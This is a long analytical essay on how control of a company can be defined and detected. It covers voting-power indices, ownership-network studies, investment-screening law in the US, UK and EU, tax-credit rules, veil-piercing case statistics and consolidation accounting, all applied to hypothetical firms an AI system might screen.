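The control algorithm treats Alder's 30% of Dogwood as no control, which seems to understate Alder's power when no other shareholder has more than 1%. Game theorists have proposed several ways to measure voting power by how often a voter is decisive. Suppose each 1% of Dogwood carries one vote and a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes.

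The Shapley–Shubik index measures a shareholder's power as the probability that it brings the yes side to at least 51 votes when shareholders join one at a time in random order. Alder has 30 votes, so it is decisive if between 21 and 50 of the small shareholders join before it. The number ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 70, and Alder is decisive in 30 of those 71 cases, so its power is 30/71, or about 42%.

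The Banzhaf index is the proportion of all possible combinations of the other shareholders, regardless of order, in which adding Alder turns defeat into victory. Alder again needs between 21 and 50 small shareholders on the yes side. There are far more ways to choose 35 people out of 70 than to choose 5 or 65, just as tossing 70 coins will almost always give between 21 and 50 heads. Alder's power on this measure is therefore 99.97%.

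This is the absolute form of the index. The normalized form rescales everyone's scores to add up to 100% (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026, *Power and Control in Complex Networks*). That would give Alder 99.0%, so rescaling does not explain the difference from 42%.

The measures give different results because they are based on different assumptions about the small shareholders. The Banzhaf index suits people who decide independently, so that their votes roughly cancel out. The Shapley–Shubik index gives a lopsided split the same chance as an even one, which suits people who react to the same news or follow the same adviser. Neither index accounts for an organized campaign, in which 51 small shareholders could defeat Alder every time. Both also assume that everybody votes. If a proposal needed only a majority of the votes cast, and no more than 29 of the small shareholders voted, Alder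 could pass it alone.

Vitali and colleagues use three other models of control. Their threshold model gives full control to an owner with more than half the shares and none to the others. In their linear model, control equals the share owned. Their relative model squares each owner's share and divides the result by the sum of all the owners' squared shares, so an owner with a much larger share than the rest gets a high score. The table shows all five measures for Dogwood and two versions of Cedar.

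| Measure | Alder in Dogwood | Birch in Cedar, one other owner | Birch in Cedar, 50 other owners with 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 42% | 50% | 98% |
| Relative | 93% | 50% | 98% |
| Banzhaf | 99.97% | 50% | almost 100% |

For Cedar, the voting-power indices distinguish between two cases that the percentages could not. They show an even balance if a single American company owns the other half, and near-total power for Birch if 50 small investors do. For Dogwood, an AI could justify almost any answer by choosing a formula. A high score on some of the measures is a good reason to investigate, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much power amounts to control. Abeltino and colleagues add that the indices were designed for a single vote and handle cross-shareholdings poorly. Legal definitions of control also depend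 on other evidence, such as contracts and the right to appoint directors.

### Real ownership networks

Vitali and colleagues built a global ownership network from a 2007 commercial database. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations and followed ownership links in both directions, which gave them 600,508 nodes and about a million links. The top 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' value, measured by revenue. A core of 147 corporations, three quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40% of the control over that value and almost fully controlled itself.

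These results barely depended on the choice of model. The number of top shareholders was 737 under the threshold model, 763 under the linear model and 648 under the relative model. This supports the finding about the overall concentration of control, but the choice of model still matters for a single company like Dogwood, for which the same models give 0%, 30% and 93%.

Vitali and colleagues call the core a "super-entity", but note that no study had established whether it had ever acted as a bloc. Researchers also disagree about how much banks and investment funds use their votes. An AI that counted the core as one organization would wrongly refuse to serve Barclays because of a ban on JPMorgan Chase.

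None of this tests whether a program can name the right controller of a particular company. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, ran what they describe as the first such test. Their algorithm, α-ICON, changes integrated ownership by giving less weight to longer paths:

W + αW² + α²W³ + … = W(I − αW)⁻¹

If α is 0, only direct holdings count. It was mostly set to 0.999, which counts long chains almost in full but keeps the sum finite when there are loops. The algorithm then picks the owner with the largest total among those that nobody else owns, most of which are people.

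They applied it to 4.2 million active companies in the British register of people with significant control. Loops slow the calculation, so the program first removes every point that has no owner or owns nothing, and repeats this until no such points remain. Only 517 companies were left, and the program could handle everything else by following the ownership links.

Polovnikov and colleagues checked the answers against the lists of subsidiaries that companies with shares or debt traded in the United States have to file there. α-ICON ranked the right parent first for 96.1% of 1,007 British subsidiaries and in the top five for 99.8%. Some of these parents were far up the ownership chain, in one case with 11 companies between parent and subsidiary. A method based on direct voting power got only 38.5% right.

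However, the 96% success rate excludes 355 of the 1,362 links originally on the lists, which the researchers dropped because the register had no path from the parent to the subsidiary. If those count as failures, the rate falls to about 71%. That is probably a little low, since some of the 355 may have been in the register under names the researchers couldn't match. But a business that wants to know who is behind a customer cannot leave out the cases where the register has no path. The parents in this test had also published lists of their subsidiaries, which a company trying to evade a ban would not do.

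The register also reports holdings only in bands, such as 25% to 50%, and leaves out small ones. Polovnikov and colleagues take the midpoint of each band and rescale the listed holdings to add up to 100%. If Dogwood were British, Alder would be its only listed owner, and the rescaling would give Alder all of it. This would happen even if three shareholders allied with each other held the other 70% in equal stakes and could outvote Alder.

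### Finding the missing arrows

If a register doesn't name a company's parent, software might try to infer it from other records. Gupta (2026) tested this in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, using a benchmark called CORPFAM. Finding a parent differs from deciding whether two records describe the same company, because a parent and its subsidiary are different companies. In one of Gupta's examples, HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, which can't be inferred from their names.

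The benchmark comes from 6.6 million records of US federal contract awards in the 2025 financial year, in which each supplier names its ultimate parent. Some 86% of the suppliers that named a parent named themselves, so Gupta removed those answers and a few hundred doubtful links. That left 13,716 true pairs, to which Gupta added three false pairs for each true one. The results depended heavily on how similar the names were:

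- For true pairs with identical names, the best method of comparing text found 100%.
- For true pairs that shared a distinctive word, it found 49.9%.
- For true pairs that shared no distinctive word, it found 4.2%.

A small neural network that compares meanings raised the second figure to 64.3% but the third only to 4.7%. More than half of the true pairs have identical names, so the text method still reached an overall F1 of 76.8%.

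Most of these links are lost before matching starts. Gupta tried seven ways of choosing which records to compare, including shared words, similar sounds, similar meanings and nearby addresses. Together they proposed 13 million pairs but missed 93.2% of the true pairs whose names had nothing in common. Two of the methods rely on shared words, so they could not find these pairs, and each of the other five found less than 3%. Alder, Birch and Cedar have no words in common either, so software of this kind would rarely compare them.

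Addresses were of little use because only 5.9% of the parents had ever received a contract themselves, and the data had no address for the rest. A parent may receive no contracts because it is a holding company that only owns shares. The missing addresses almost misled Gupta. In an early version of the benchmark, a model reached an F1 of 88% on the hardest pairs by learning that parents usually had no address, without learning anything about who owned whom.

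Most of these hard links seem to be real rather than mistakes in the data. Gupta compared 794 of them with the subsidiary lists that parents file with the US securities regulator, and the lists confirmed 64.2%. When Gupta used the lists of randomly chosen other parents, the figure fell to 0.16%. Many of the unconfirmed links may also be real, since companies can leave minor subsidiaries off these lists.

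But the records contain errors. The government publishes the same registrations through two channels, a bulk archive and a service for looking up single companies. Gupta found 248 suppliers for which both channels listed a separate parent, and in 18.5% of these cases the parents were substantively different. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 24%. Some of the companies had changed hands between the two versions, some registrations were out of date after a takeover, and some entries were wrong. The archive also lists a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses.

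Software can't easily remove such errors by looking for parents whose names don't match their subsidiaries' names, because Gupta found that this rule would also remove real groups such as Berkshire Hathaway. An AI that finds an unexpected parent in a register should therefore look for a second source before it refuses a customer, and especially before it accepts that parent's consent.

### Models that can search filings

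The low scores come from programs that compare names and addresses. Gupta did not test models that can search company filings, or whether large language models already know who owns whom, so the scores are little evidence of what a current AI agent could do. It could probably find HEICO's ownership of Blue Aerospace with a search or two, because it is in a public filing. The 64.2% confirmation rate also shows that filings contain many of the answers. But Gupta began with the supposed parent and checked its list, whereas an AI that receives an order from Birch has to find Alder first.

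Newer systems do search filings, but for other purposes. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes AI agents that collect company accounts from the Greek business registry and turn to commercial databases if the registry has nothing. The system reports what is missing instead of letting a model guess. In *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026), agents read American annual reports to find which companies depend on one another economically. When a report mentions only "our largest customer", an agent may work out who that is, but it has to mark the link as inferred, limit its confidence and keep the quotation. This could help with Elm, which sells only to Alder but has no ownership link to it.

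Neither system was built to find a company's hidden parent, and there seems to be no published figure for how often a model with access to filings can do so. Part of the reason may be a lack of suitable data. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) reports that there was no public benchmark for systems that check customers using graphs, because the real data is private, so it uses about 10,000 invented customers. CORPFAM could fill part of this gap if somebody gave a model the names of the subsidiaries in it and a search tool. Gupta warns that a model may have seen the filings in training, which would make it hard to measure how well the model searches. An AI enforcing a ban can use a parent's name it remembers just as well as one it finds, unless the company has been sold since the model was trained.

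Filings are unlikely to help with Fir, whose nominee agreement is private. The best public evidence on such arrangements comes from leaks. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) uses leaked offshore records that journalists have published as a graph of about 814,000 entities. It treats the 84,172 known links to beneficial owners as hidden and tests whether a program could recover them from the rest of the graph. The test is imperfect because many owners appear only in documents that nobody has added to the graph, so a program that correctly linked Fir to Alder could still be marked wrong.

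## Control without a majority in foreign investment screening

Even a complete graph of shareholdings would not show who can veto a factory closure or cancel a company's main contract. Governments that screen foreign investment look for these powers, because a foreign investor could use them to obtain a technology or shut down a supplier to the army. If the threshold for control were 50%, as it is in the American sanctions rules, a buyer could take 49%, negotiate a veto over every important decision, and avoid screening. Screening laws therefore consider more than the percentage owned when they define control.

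A standard also suits investment screening better than routine customer checks. Officials review at most a thousand or so deals a year, the deals vary considerably, and the buyer has to hand over the contracts. A supplier's AI may process that many orders in a morning, and most customers would not send it a contract.

### The American definition

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. For these reviews, the federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, directly or indirectly. The power counts even if the investor has never used it.

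Control can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, from board seats, or from the right to vote other people's shares. It can also come from a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement to act together, or "other means", so the definition excludes no source of power.

The regulation lists ten important matters, and others of similar weight also count. The ten include selling any of the main assets, merging or dissolving the company, closing or moving a factory or laboratory, approving the budget, entering new lines of business, and signing or ending significant contracts. They also include hiring and firing senior managers or any staff with access to sensitive technology, and setting the policy on confidential information.

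Small investors usually want some protection against being cheated by the majority, and the definition allows for that. Six rights do not amount to control by themselves:

- blocking a sale or pledge of all or nearly all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors
- blocking guarantees of the majority investors' debts
- buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage
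- blocking changes to the rights attached to the investor's own class of shares
- blocking changes to the company's constitution on any of these points

CFIUS decides case by case whether any other protection is equally harmless. A veto over selling "all or substantially all" of the assets is on the harmless list, while the power to decide on the sale of any one principal asset is on the list of important matters. An AI that summarized both clauses as "veto over asset sales" would omit the difference that decides the case.

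### Small stakes with large powers

The regulation includes eight worked examples. In one, a foreign company buys 9% of an American business and gets the right to veto the dismissal of its senior executives. This gives the company control, because choosing and dismissing senior managers is an important matter and the veto is not among the six protections. In another, a foreign fund with 7% has control because it can terminate the business's significant contracts. But a foreign company with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the listed protections does not have control, and neither does one with 20% that has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive. In these four examples, the two investors with control hold smaller stakes than the two without it.

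Several parties can also control the same company. In a partnership where two investors hold 49% each and the managing partner holds 2%, the managing partner alone has control if it makes all the decisions. If the two investors can veto major investments and choose who sits on the boards of the companies the partnership owns, all three have control.

In another of the eCFR cases, an American owns half of a company and five foreign investors own the other half. The foreign investors have control if they have arranged to vote as a block, but not if they act independently. Birch necessarily casts its 50% of Cedar's votes as a block, so it would probably have control even if a single American company owned the other half. That American company would also have control.

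A golden share is a share that carries vetoes out of proportion to its value. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received one as a condition of the deal. Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares, but it needs the president's consent to move the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production out of the country, and faces limits on closing plants. An ownership test would attribute US Steel entirely to Nippon Steel. The CFIUS definition of control concerns only foreign investors. If a foreign government held the same share, its powers over plants would very likely amount to control, because the definition lists closing or relocating production facilities among the important matters.

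The American definition thus treats veto power as control. That makes sense for an exclusion constraint, because a barred company with a veto can extract favours in return for not using it. It makes much less sense for a protective constraint, because the president's power to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters doesn't let him permit an AI to read the company's files. An AI that needs consent should look for somebody who can give it on the company's behalf, and where several parties hold vetoes, it may need all of them to agree.

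### Investments that fall short of control

Since 2020, CFIUS has also reviewed some investments that do not give the investor control. The Treasury Department's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800* describes them as investments that give a foreign person specified access to information, certain rights, or involvement in substantive decisions at certain American businesses. For example, a board seat or access to unpublished technical details would be enough. The category covers only businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

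This category exists because a foreign investor may be able to do harm without controlling a company, for example by seeing its chip designs. A ban meant to keep a technology out of Alder's hands would miss the same risk if it covered only companies that Alder controls. It would also need a test for what Alder's people can see.

### Britain's steps and Europe's new regulation

Under the first tests in Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor gains control of a company when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. These thresholds correspond to powers over company resolutions. British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, which is how they change their constitution, so an investor with more than 25% of the votes can always block one. An investor with more than 50% can pass ordinary resolutions, and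 one with 75% can pass special resolutions.

The Act also covers an investor that gains "material influence" over a company's policy, whatever percentage it holds. The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* explains that buyers must notify the government of certain acquisitions of control in 17 sensitive areas of the economy and wait for approval. This duty applies when a buyer crosses a percentage threshold but not when it gains only material influence, though the government can still call in such a deal for review. Buyers therefore have a fixed rule for when to notify, and officials can apply the broader material influence standard to an investor that stops at 24%.

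The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) covers investments that create lasting and direct links and let the investor participate effectively in managing or controlling a company. It sets no percentage threshold itself, although member states may set thresholds for votes. Under its preamble, an investor certainly participates effectively if it can determine the company's commercial policy, alone or with others. It may also do so if it can "materially impact" the company's decisions through shares, votes, contracts, significant board representation or a supplier's leverage. Purely financial investments are exempt.

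According to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026), the regulation takes effect on 17 January 2028 and sets a minimum that national rules can exceed. All 27 member states already screen investments, so until that date an AI would have to look up the law of the country concerned.

Two of its definitions would help with Fir. Beneficial owners include anyone on whose behalf the investment is made, so naming a nominee is not enough. Where nobody can identify a human owner, as with many companies listed on a stock exchange, the beneficial owner is the company or trust at the highest identifiable level. A truthful answer about Fir could then name Alder even if Alder had thousands of small shareholders, while a register limited to human beings might not list Alder.

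Elm is harder to classify under the European test, because a foreign investment requires the investor to make capital available. Alder gives Elm orders but has put no money into it. The American definition of control has no such requirement, and "contractual arrangements" or "other means" could well describe Alder's power over Elm. CFIUS would still need a transaction to review, but an AI using only the definition could apply it without one.

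### Effective control in the American tax code

In July 2025, Congress restricted tax credits for clean energy to keep them from companies under Chinese influence. The restrictions apply to tax years that began after 4 July 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *26 U.S.C. Chapter 79*. They depend on a category called specified foreign entities, which covers companies on several government lists and companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company counts as foreign-influenced, and can lose the credits, if any of these is true:

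- One specified foreign entity owns at least 25% of it.
- Several of them together own at least 40%.
- It has issued at least 15% of its debt to them.
- One of them can directly appoint a director or senior officer.
- In the previous year, it paid one of them under a contract that gives the recipient effective control of its production or facility.

A program could check the first four conditions from a list of owners, lenders and appointment rights, but the fifth depends on the contract. Effective control includes the right to decide how much a plant produces and when, to choose who may buy the output, or to be the only one allowed to operate or repair essential equipment. Mondaq's *IRS Releases Guidance Regarding Material Assistance Rules* reports that electricity projects get no credit if a payment was made the year before under a contract giving such control. These conditions could cover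 Elm if it paid to use Alder's computers under a contract that gave Alder such powers.

For licences, Congress turned the standard into something close to a rule. Suppose an American battery maker licenses a patented process from a specified foreign entity, signs the agreement in August 2025 and pays a royalty. Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* explains that the payment and the date are enough to establish the licensor's effective control. The battery maker is therefore foreign-influenced, even if the licensor can't decide anything at the factory.

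The Internal Revenue Service confirmed this reading in February 2026, in Notice 2026-15. The law lists several features of a licence that show effective control, including the licensor's right to direct how the plant operates and a signing date on or after 4 July 2025. A&O Shearman's *IRS publishes guidance for the purposes of determining material assistance* reports that any one of these features is enough. An AI could apply the date test very reliably, since it needs only the licensor's status, the date and proof of payment. But a licence that gives the licensor no power over the plant fails in the same way as one that gives it full control. Modifying an older licence also makes it subject to the date test, so companies have a reason to leave outdated agreements unchanged.

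There is little guidance outside licences. The notice gives only one example of a contract that confers effective control, according to Law360's *Parsing Clarifications on Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits*. Steptoe's *Treasury Issues Initial Guidance to Determine Material Assistance* likewise finds that the notice leaves key questions about ownership and control open.

### What the reviews cost

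CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, including 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. It cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice. More than half of the notices (114) went on to an investigation. Notices took a median of 45 days if they closed in the first stage and 91 if they closed in an investigation.

The law allows 45 days for the first stage and another 45 for the second, so these medians may reflect the deadlines more than the difficulty of the cases. They also understate some waits, because refiling a withdrawn notice starts a new clock and the figures leave out days when government shutdowns stopped the work. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. Few deals fail outright. In 2025, parties abandoned 10 of the withdrawn notices, some for commercial reasons, and the president issued two decisions. Kirkland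 & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that the share of notices with conditions held steady at 12% while withdrawals and abandonments rose.

Britain received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*, the government cleared 95.6% of notified deals in the initial review, which lasts up to 30 working days. The review starts only once officials accept the notification as complete, and the median time for this rose from 7 working days to 11 for mandatory filings. Deals that went to a detailed review took a median of 47 more working days if the government cleared them without conditions, and 97 if it imposed conditions. The government issued nine final orders, of which eight attached conditions and one blocked a deal.

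The vagueness of the control test does not explain all of this. Officials presumably spend most of their time deciding whether an investor is dangerous, which they would still have to do if control meant exactly 50%. In Britain, the numerical thresholds themselves create much of the work. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 retrospective ones. Only six notified deals, or about one in 220, ended in a final order. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* mentions existing concerns that the regime is too broad.

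The British figures suggest what a two-stage check might cost a business. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* puts the share of notified deals that officials called in for a detailed review at 4.4%. If an AI screened 10,000 customers and referred the same share to a person, 440 files would need review. At half a day each, that is 220 working days, or about a year's work for one employee. A bank could easily afford that, but a small software company might prefer a cruder rule.

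### Objections to case-by-case control

Investors complain that they cannot tell in advance what counts as control. The law firm Pillsbury says Congress left the definition to CFIUS, which took a "functional" approach that "eschews bright lines". The approach was deliberate, and an older summary on Mondaq explains that CFIUS is supposed to consider all the relevant facts. The defence is that a hostile buyer would know exactly where to stop if there were a bright line.

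Parties who are unsure can also file a declaration with CFIUS and get a response within 30 days, though in about a third of its responses in 2025 CFIUS asked for a full notice or reached no conclusion. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it will not normally reopen it unless somebody made a material misstatement or broke the conditions, so the outcome is fairly secure for anyone who files. This is less help to a company's suppliers and customers, who have nobody to ask and must judge for themselves.

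A second complaint is that vague terms leave room for politics. President Biden blocked the US Steel deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it five months later. The terms by then included a golden share, but few people would attribute the whole difference to that. Yet nobody doubted that buying all of US Steel would bring control. The presidents disagreed about whether that control was acceptable, so a precise definition of control would not have limited their discretion. The European Union tries to limit such discretion by letting the parties state their views before an unfavourable decision and giving them a right to challenge it in court.

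The secrecy seems to me the most damaging point for an AI, because it removes the cases from which anyone could learn.

 

By law, CFIUS must keep confidential what the parties tell it, and even the fact that they filed. Britain need not publish anything about a deal until it makes a final order, when it must publish a notice of that order (UK Government, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2022). Kaplow expected precedents to gradually turn a standard into a rule, but that can't happen if nobody outside the government can read them.

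The secrecy has decent reasons. Companies would be less willing to hand over their contracts if competitors could see them, and some of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an American appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. An AI that refuses a customer could meet the same standard by naming the shareholding or contract clause it relied on.

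### Is Dogwood under Alder's control?

Suppose Alder is a foreign company, and also a specified foreign entity for the tax rules. Its 30% of Dogwood gets a different answer from each test:

| Test | Numerical line | Alder's 30% of Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| American investment screening | None | Possibly control, depending on Alder's other rights |
| British investment screening | 25%, 50% and 75% | Control, from the moment Alder passed 25% |
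| EU regulation from 2028 | None at EU level | Covered if Alder can materially affect Dogwood's decisions |
| American tax credits | 25% for a single owner | Dogwood is foreign-influenced |

An AI could give the British and tax answers from the percentage alone. Under the American screening test, a 30% stake alongside 70 holders of 1% each looks like a dominant minority, and the voting-power indices mostly support that reading. Showing that it had never opposed Dogwood's managers would not help Alder, because the test counts unused power, but an irrevocable promise to stay passive might help a great deal.

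To go further, the AI would need facts that ownership registers generally leave out:

- how many of the small shareholders usually vote, and whether any of them have agreed to vote together
- whether a private agreement lets Alder choose directors or veto the budget, a factory closure or the dismissal of a manager
- whether Alder has promised to stay passive, and whether it can withdraw the promise
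- whether Alder also lends to Dogwood, licenses technology to it or buys most of its output, and what those contracts allow Alder to stop
- which of Dogwood's confidential information reaches Alder's staff

Some of this may be public. A company listed on a stock exchange often publishes the results of its shareholder votes, and in Britain anyone can read a company's constitution, where special share rights may appear. Private agreements and informal understandings are harder to discover. CFIUS can learn about them because a buyer who hides one risks losing its clearance later. A supplier could do something similar on a small scale by asking Dogwood for a signed statement, like the one suggested for Fir, saying whether anyone outside its management can decide or block any of the ten important matters. Dogwood's managers could answer honestly about the agreements they know of, but they might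 not know that 21 of their small shareholders had promised Alder their votes.

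## Whether the parts operate as one

Alder owns no shares in Elm, but its managers tell Elm's staff what to do each day, so it doesn't need a veto. This daily direction is the main evidence under the integration test, which is used to decide whether entities operate as one. Courts, tax authorities and accountants each use a version of this test for their own purposes. Critch's mathematical definition of a boundary provides another version, based on information flow instead of a legal category.

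### When a court makes the shareholder pay

A company's debts are ordinarily its own, but a court sometimes orders a shareholder to pay them. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. American judges look for signs such as these:

- The shareholder mixed the company's money with its own.
- The company had too little capital for its likely debts.
- Nobody held board meetings or kept proper records.
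- The shareholder dominated the company, which did nothing independently.
- The two shared staff, offices, directors or business activities.
- The shareholder misled a creditor about the company's finances or about who would pay.

These lists give limited guidance. Macey and Mitts point out in *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014) that some courts treat not paying dividends as a reason to pierce the veil, while others treat paying them as one. Judges also rely on labels such as "alter ego" and "instrumentality", which state the conclusion without explaining it. An AI that learned this vocabulary could write a convincing opinion for either outcome.

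Several researchers have therefore counted how often courts pierce the corporate veil. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, coded 1,583 American cases decided up to 1985 and found that courts pierced it in 40.2% of them. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) applied his method to 198 cases from 2006 to 2014 and pooled them with two earlier samples. Courts pierced the veil in 32.5% of the resulting 662 cases, all decided after 1985. The table shows how often they did so when the judge found a particular factor present.

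| Factor | Up to 1985 | 1986 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 94% | 90% |
| Intertwined money or activities | 85% | 90% |
| Too little capital | 73% | 88% |
| Neglected formalities | 67% | 78% |
| Domination and control | 57% | 73% |
| Overlapping people, offices or activities | 57% | 55% |

Most of these factors predict the outcome less well than the percentages suggest. The researchers recorded a factor only when the judge mentioned it, and a judge who has decided to pierce has reason to mention the factors that support that decision. Someone predicting the outcome beforehand has only the facts. After 1985, courts pierced to reach a parent company in 29 of 142 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 80% of the time.

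Thompson's breakdown of the overlap category is more useful for the integration test. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 81% of the cases where they cited shared business activities, 69% for shared employees and 65% for shared management, but only 49% for shared owners and 43% for shared directors. The 81% comes from only 43 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 90%. Still, judges seem to care more about who does the work than about who sits on both boards, although board membership is much easier for an AI to look up.

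### How predictable the courts are

Researchers disagree even about the effect of the type of claim. Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 42% of contract cases but only 31% of tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence. One might expect the reverse, because an accident victim never chose to deal with the company, while a supplier could have checked its finances first.

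*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) studied 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006, counted fraud claims separately, and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims (53% versus 46%). Counting fraud separately may not fully explain why this differs from Thompson's result, because contract claims still succeeded more often when Thompson removed the misrepresentation cases. Models trained on the two researchers' labels would learn different patterns.

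Macey and Mitts think the courts' decisions are more orderly than the opinions explaining them. They used machine learning to classify 9,380 opinions and found that three aims predicted the outcomes better than the courts' stated doctrines. The aims are to carry out the purpose of a statute, to stop shareholders from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, and to prevent favouritism among the creditors of a failing company. They found no case in which a court pierced the corporate veil solely because the company had too little capital. This fits the 88% in the table, since a court that mentions thin capital usually has another reason.

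Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, found that in about three quarters of the veil-piercing decisions examined, the court could rationally have found that the shareholder deceived creditors or improperly took the company's assets. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, similarly found a strong link between piercing and claims of crime, fraud or deception in 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014, though the overall rate of piercing was low and fluctuated.

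The outcomes are partly predictable, but the best predictor is dishonesty, which is different from integration. Elm could take every order from Alder and pay its bills on time, and no creditor would have a reason to sue. A parent could also deceive a subsidiary's creditors while the two ran entirely separate businesses. Even when a court pierces the corporate veil, it normally does so for one claim, and the company remains a separate legal person for everything else. The cases are also an unusual sample, as Thompson warns, because most disputes settle and many never reach a lawyer. The 32.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how many companies operate as part of their owners.

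One of Thompson's findings does carry over to AI. Companies sometimes ask a court to ignore their own separateness, usually to get a benefit or avoid a claim, but they succeeded in only 22 of 164 cases. Courts usually tell them that they chose the structure and must accept its disadvantages. An AI could be equally sceptical if Alder's managers changed their description of Elm whenever it suited them.

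### One business for tax purposes

American states have to decide whether the parts of a business operate as one when they tax a business that operates in many places. If the parts help one another, nobody can say exactly where the business earned its profit. The US Supreme Court therefore lets a state treat the parts as a "unitary business" and tax a share of their combined profit. California used to set its share by averaging the percentages of the business's payroll, property and sales that were in the state. If California had 8% of the payroll, 10% of the property and 12% of the sales, it could tax 10% of the profit.

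To decide whether related companies operate as one business, the US Supreme Court looks for functional integration, centralized management and economies of scale. In *Container Corporation of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), an American packaging maker had 20 foreign subsidiaries. Local managers largely ran them from day to day, and they bought only about 1% of their materials from the parent. But the parent held or guaranteed about half of their long-term debt, helped them find equipment, and advised them, drawing on its own experience in the industry. The Court upheld California's decision to treat all 21 companies as one business because the test requires a flow of value between them, which need not be a flow of goods.

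*MeadWestvaco v. Illinois Department of Revenue* (2008) concerned the paper company Mead, which had sold its Lexis legal database for about $1.5 billion. Mead had approved Lexis's annual plans and major deals and collected its spare cash every night. But the two had separate managers, sales staff and purchasing departments, and the trial court found they were not a unitary business. The Illinois courts still let the state tax a share of the gain, reasoning that Lexis had served an operational purpose for Mead. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back for the state courts to decide whether the business was unitary.

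At the time of the sale, Lexis was a division of Mead, not a separate company. Under the unitary-business test, one legal entity can therefore contain two businesses, just as one business can span 21 legal entities. An AI permitted to enter Mead's paper mills would have had good reason to ask for permission again before opening Lexis's files.

But the test is no more precise than veil piercing. In *Container*, the Supreme Court asked only whether the state court had reached a reasonable conclusion, so two states could disagree about the same group. States also generally combine companies only if they have a common majority owner. This requirement would exclude Elm, however closely it worked with Alder.

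### Enron and control by contract

Accountants have a test that could apply to Elm. Companies normally include a subsidiary's debts in their group accounts when they hold most of its votes. In the 1990s, businesses avoided this by using special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task such as holding one set of assets. Under American practice at the time, the sponsor could often leave such an entity out of its accounts if independent investors controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets.

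The energy company Enron exploited this rule. In 1997 it used a partnership called Chewco, run by an Enron employee, to buy out an investor in one of its ventures. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity. Its investors borrowed nearly all of that from a bank, and $6.6 million went back to the bank as collateral, so the money at risk fell well below 3%. In November 2001, weeks before filing for bankruptcy, Enron admitted that it should have consolidated both Chewco and the venture. The correction cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $405 million and added $628 million to its debt for 2000.

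The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, responded in 2003 with the category of variable interest entities. An entity belongs to it if, for example, its owners have put in too little equity to finance its activities without further support, or lack the power to direct them. The business that had to consolidate the entity was at first the one that stood to bear most of its expected losses. That invited companies to arrange the calculation to suit themselves. Since a 2009 reform, a business has had to consolidate such an entity if it meets two conditions:

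- It has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance.
- It must absorb losses, or may receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Neither condition requires owning shares. Several Chinese internet groups, including Alibaba, use contracts to control businesses that Chinese law restricts foreigners from owning, and they consolidate those businesses in their accounts. Under an ownership test, those businesses would belong to the Chinese citizens who hold their shares.

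Alder clearly has power over Elm, so whether it must consolidate Elm depends on how much Elm's owners have invested and who bears Elm's losses. If the owners have invested very little and Alder covers the losses, Alder would probably have to consolidate Elm. If the owners have invested enough to support the business and bear its losses, Alder probably would not, even though Alder's managers would give the same orders. This makes sense for investors, who want to know about hidden debts, but who bears Elm's losses matters much less for a ban meant to keep a technology away from Alder.

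### Measuring what leaks across a boundary

Critch's definition drops the debts and taxes and divides the world into four parts. For Elm they might be:

- **V, the inside**, which Critch calls the viscera: Elm's files, plans and private conversations.
- **A, the active boundary**, which the inside mainly controls: deliveries, invoices and outgoing email.
- **P, the passive boundary**, which the outside mainly controls: purchase orders, payments and incoming email.
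- **E, the environment**: everything else, including what Alder's managers decide in private.

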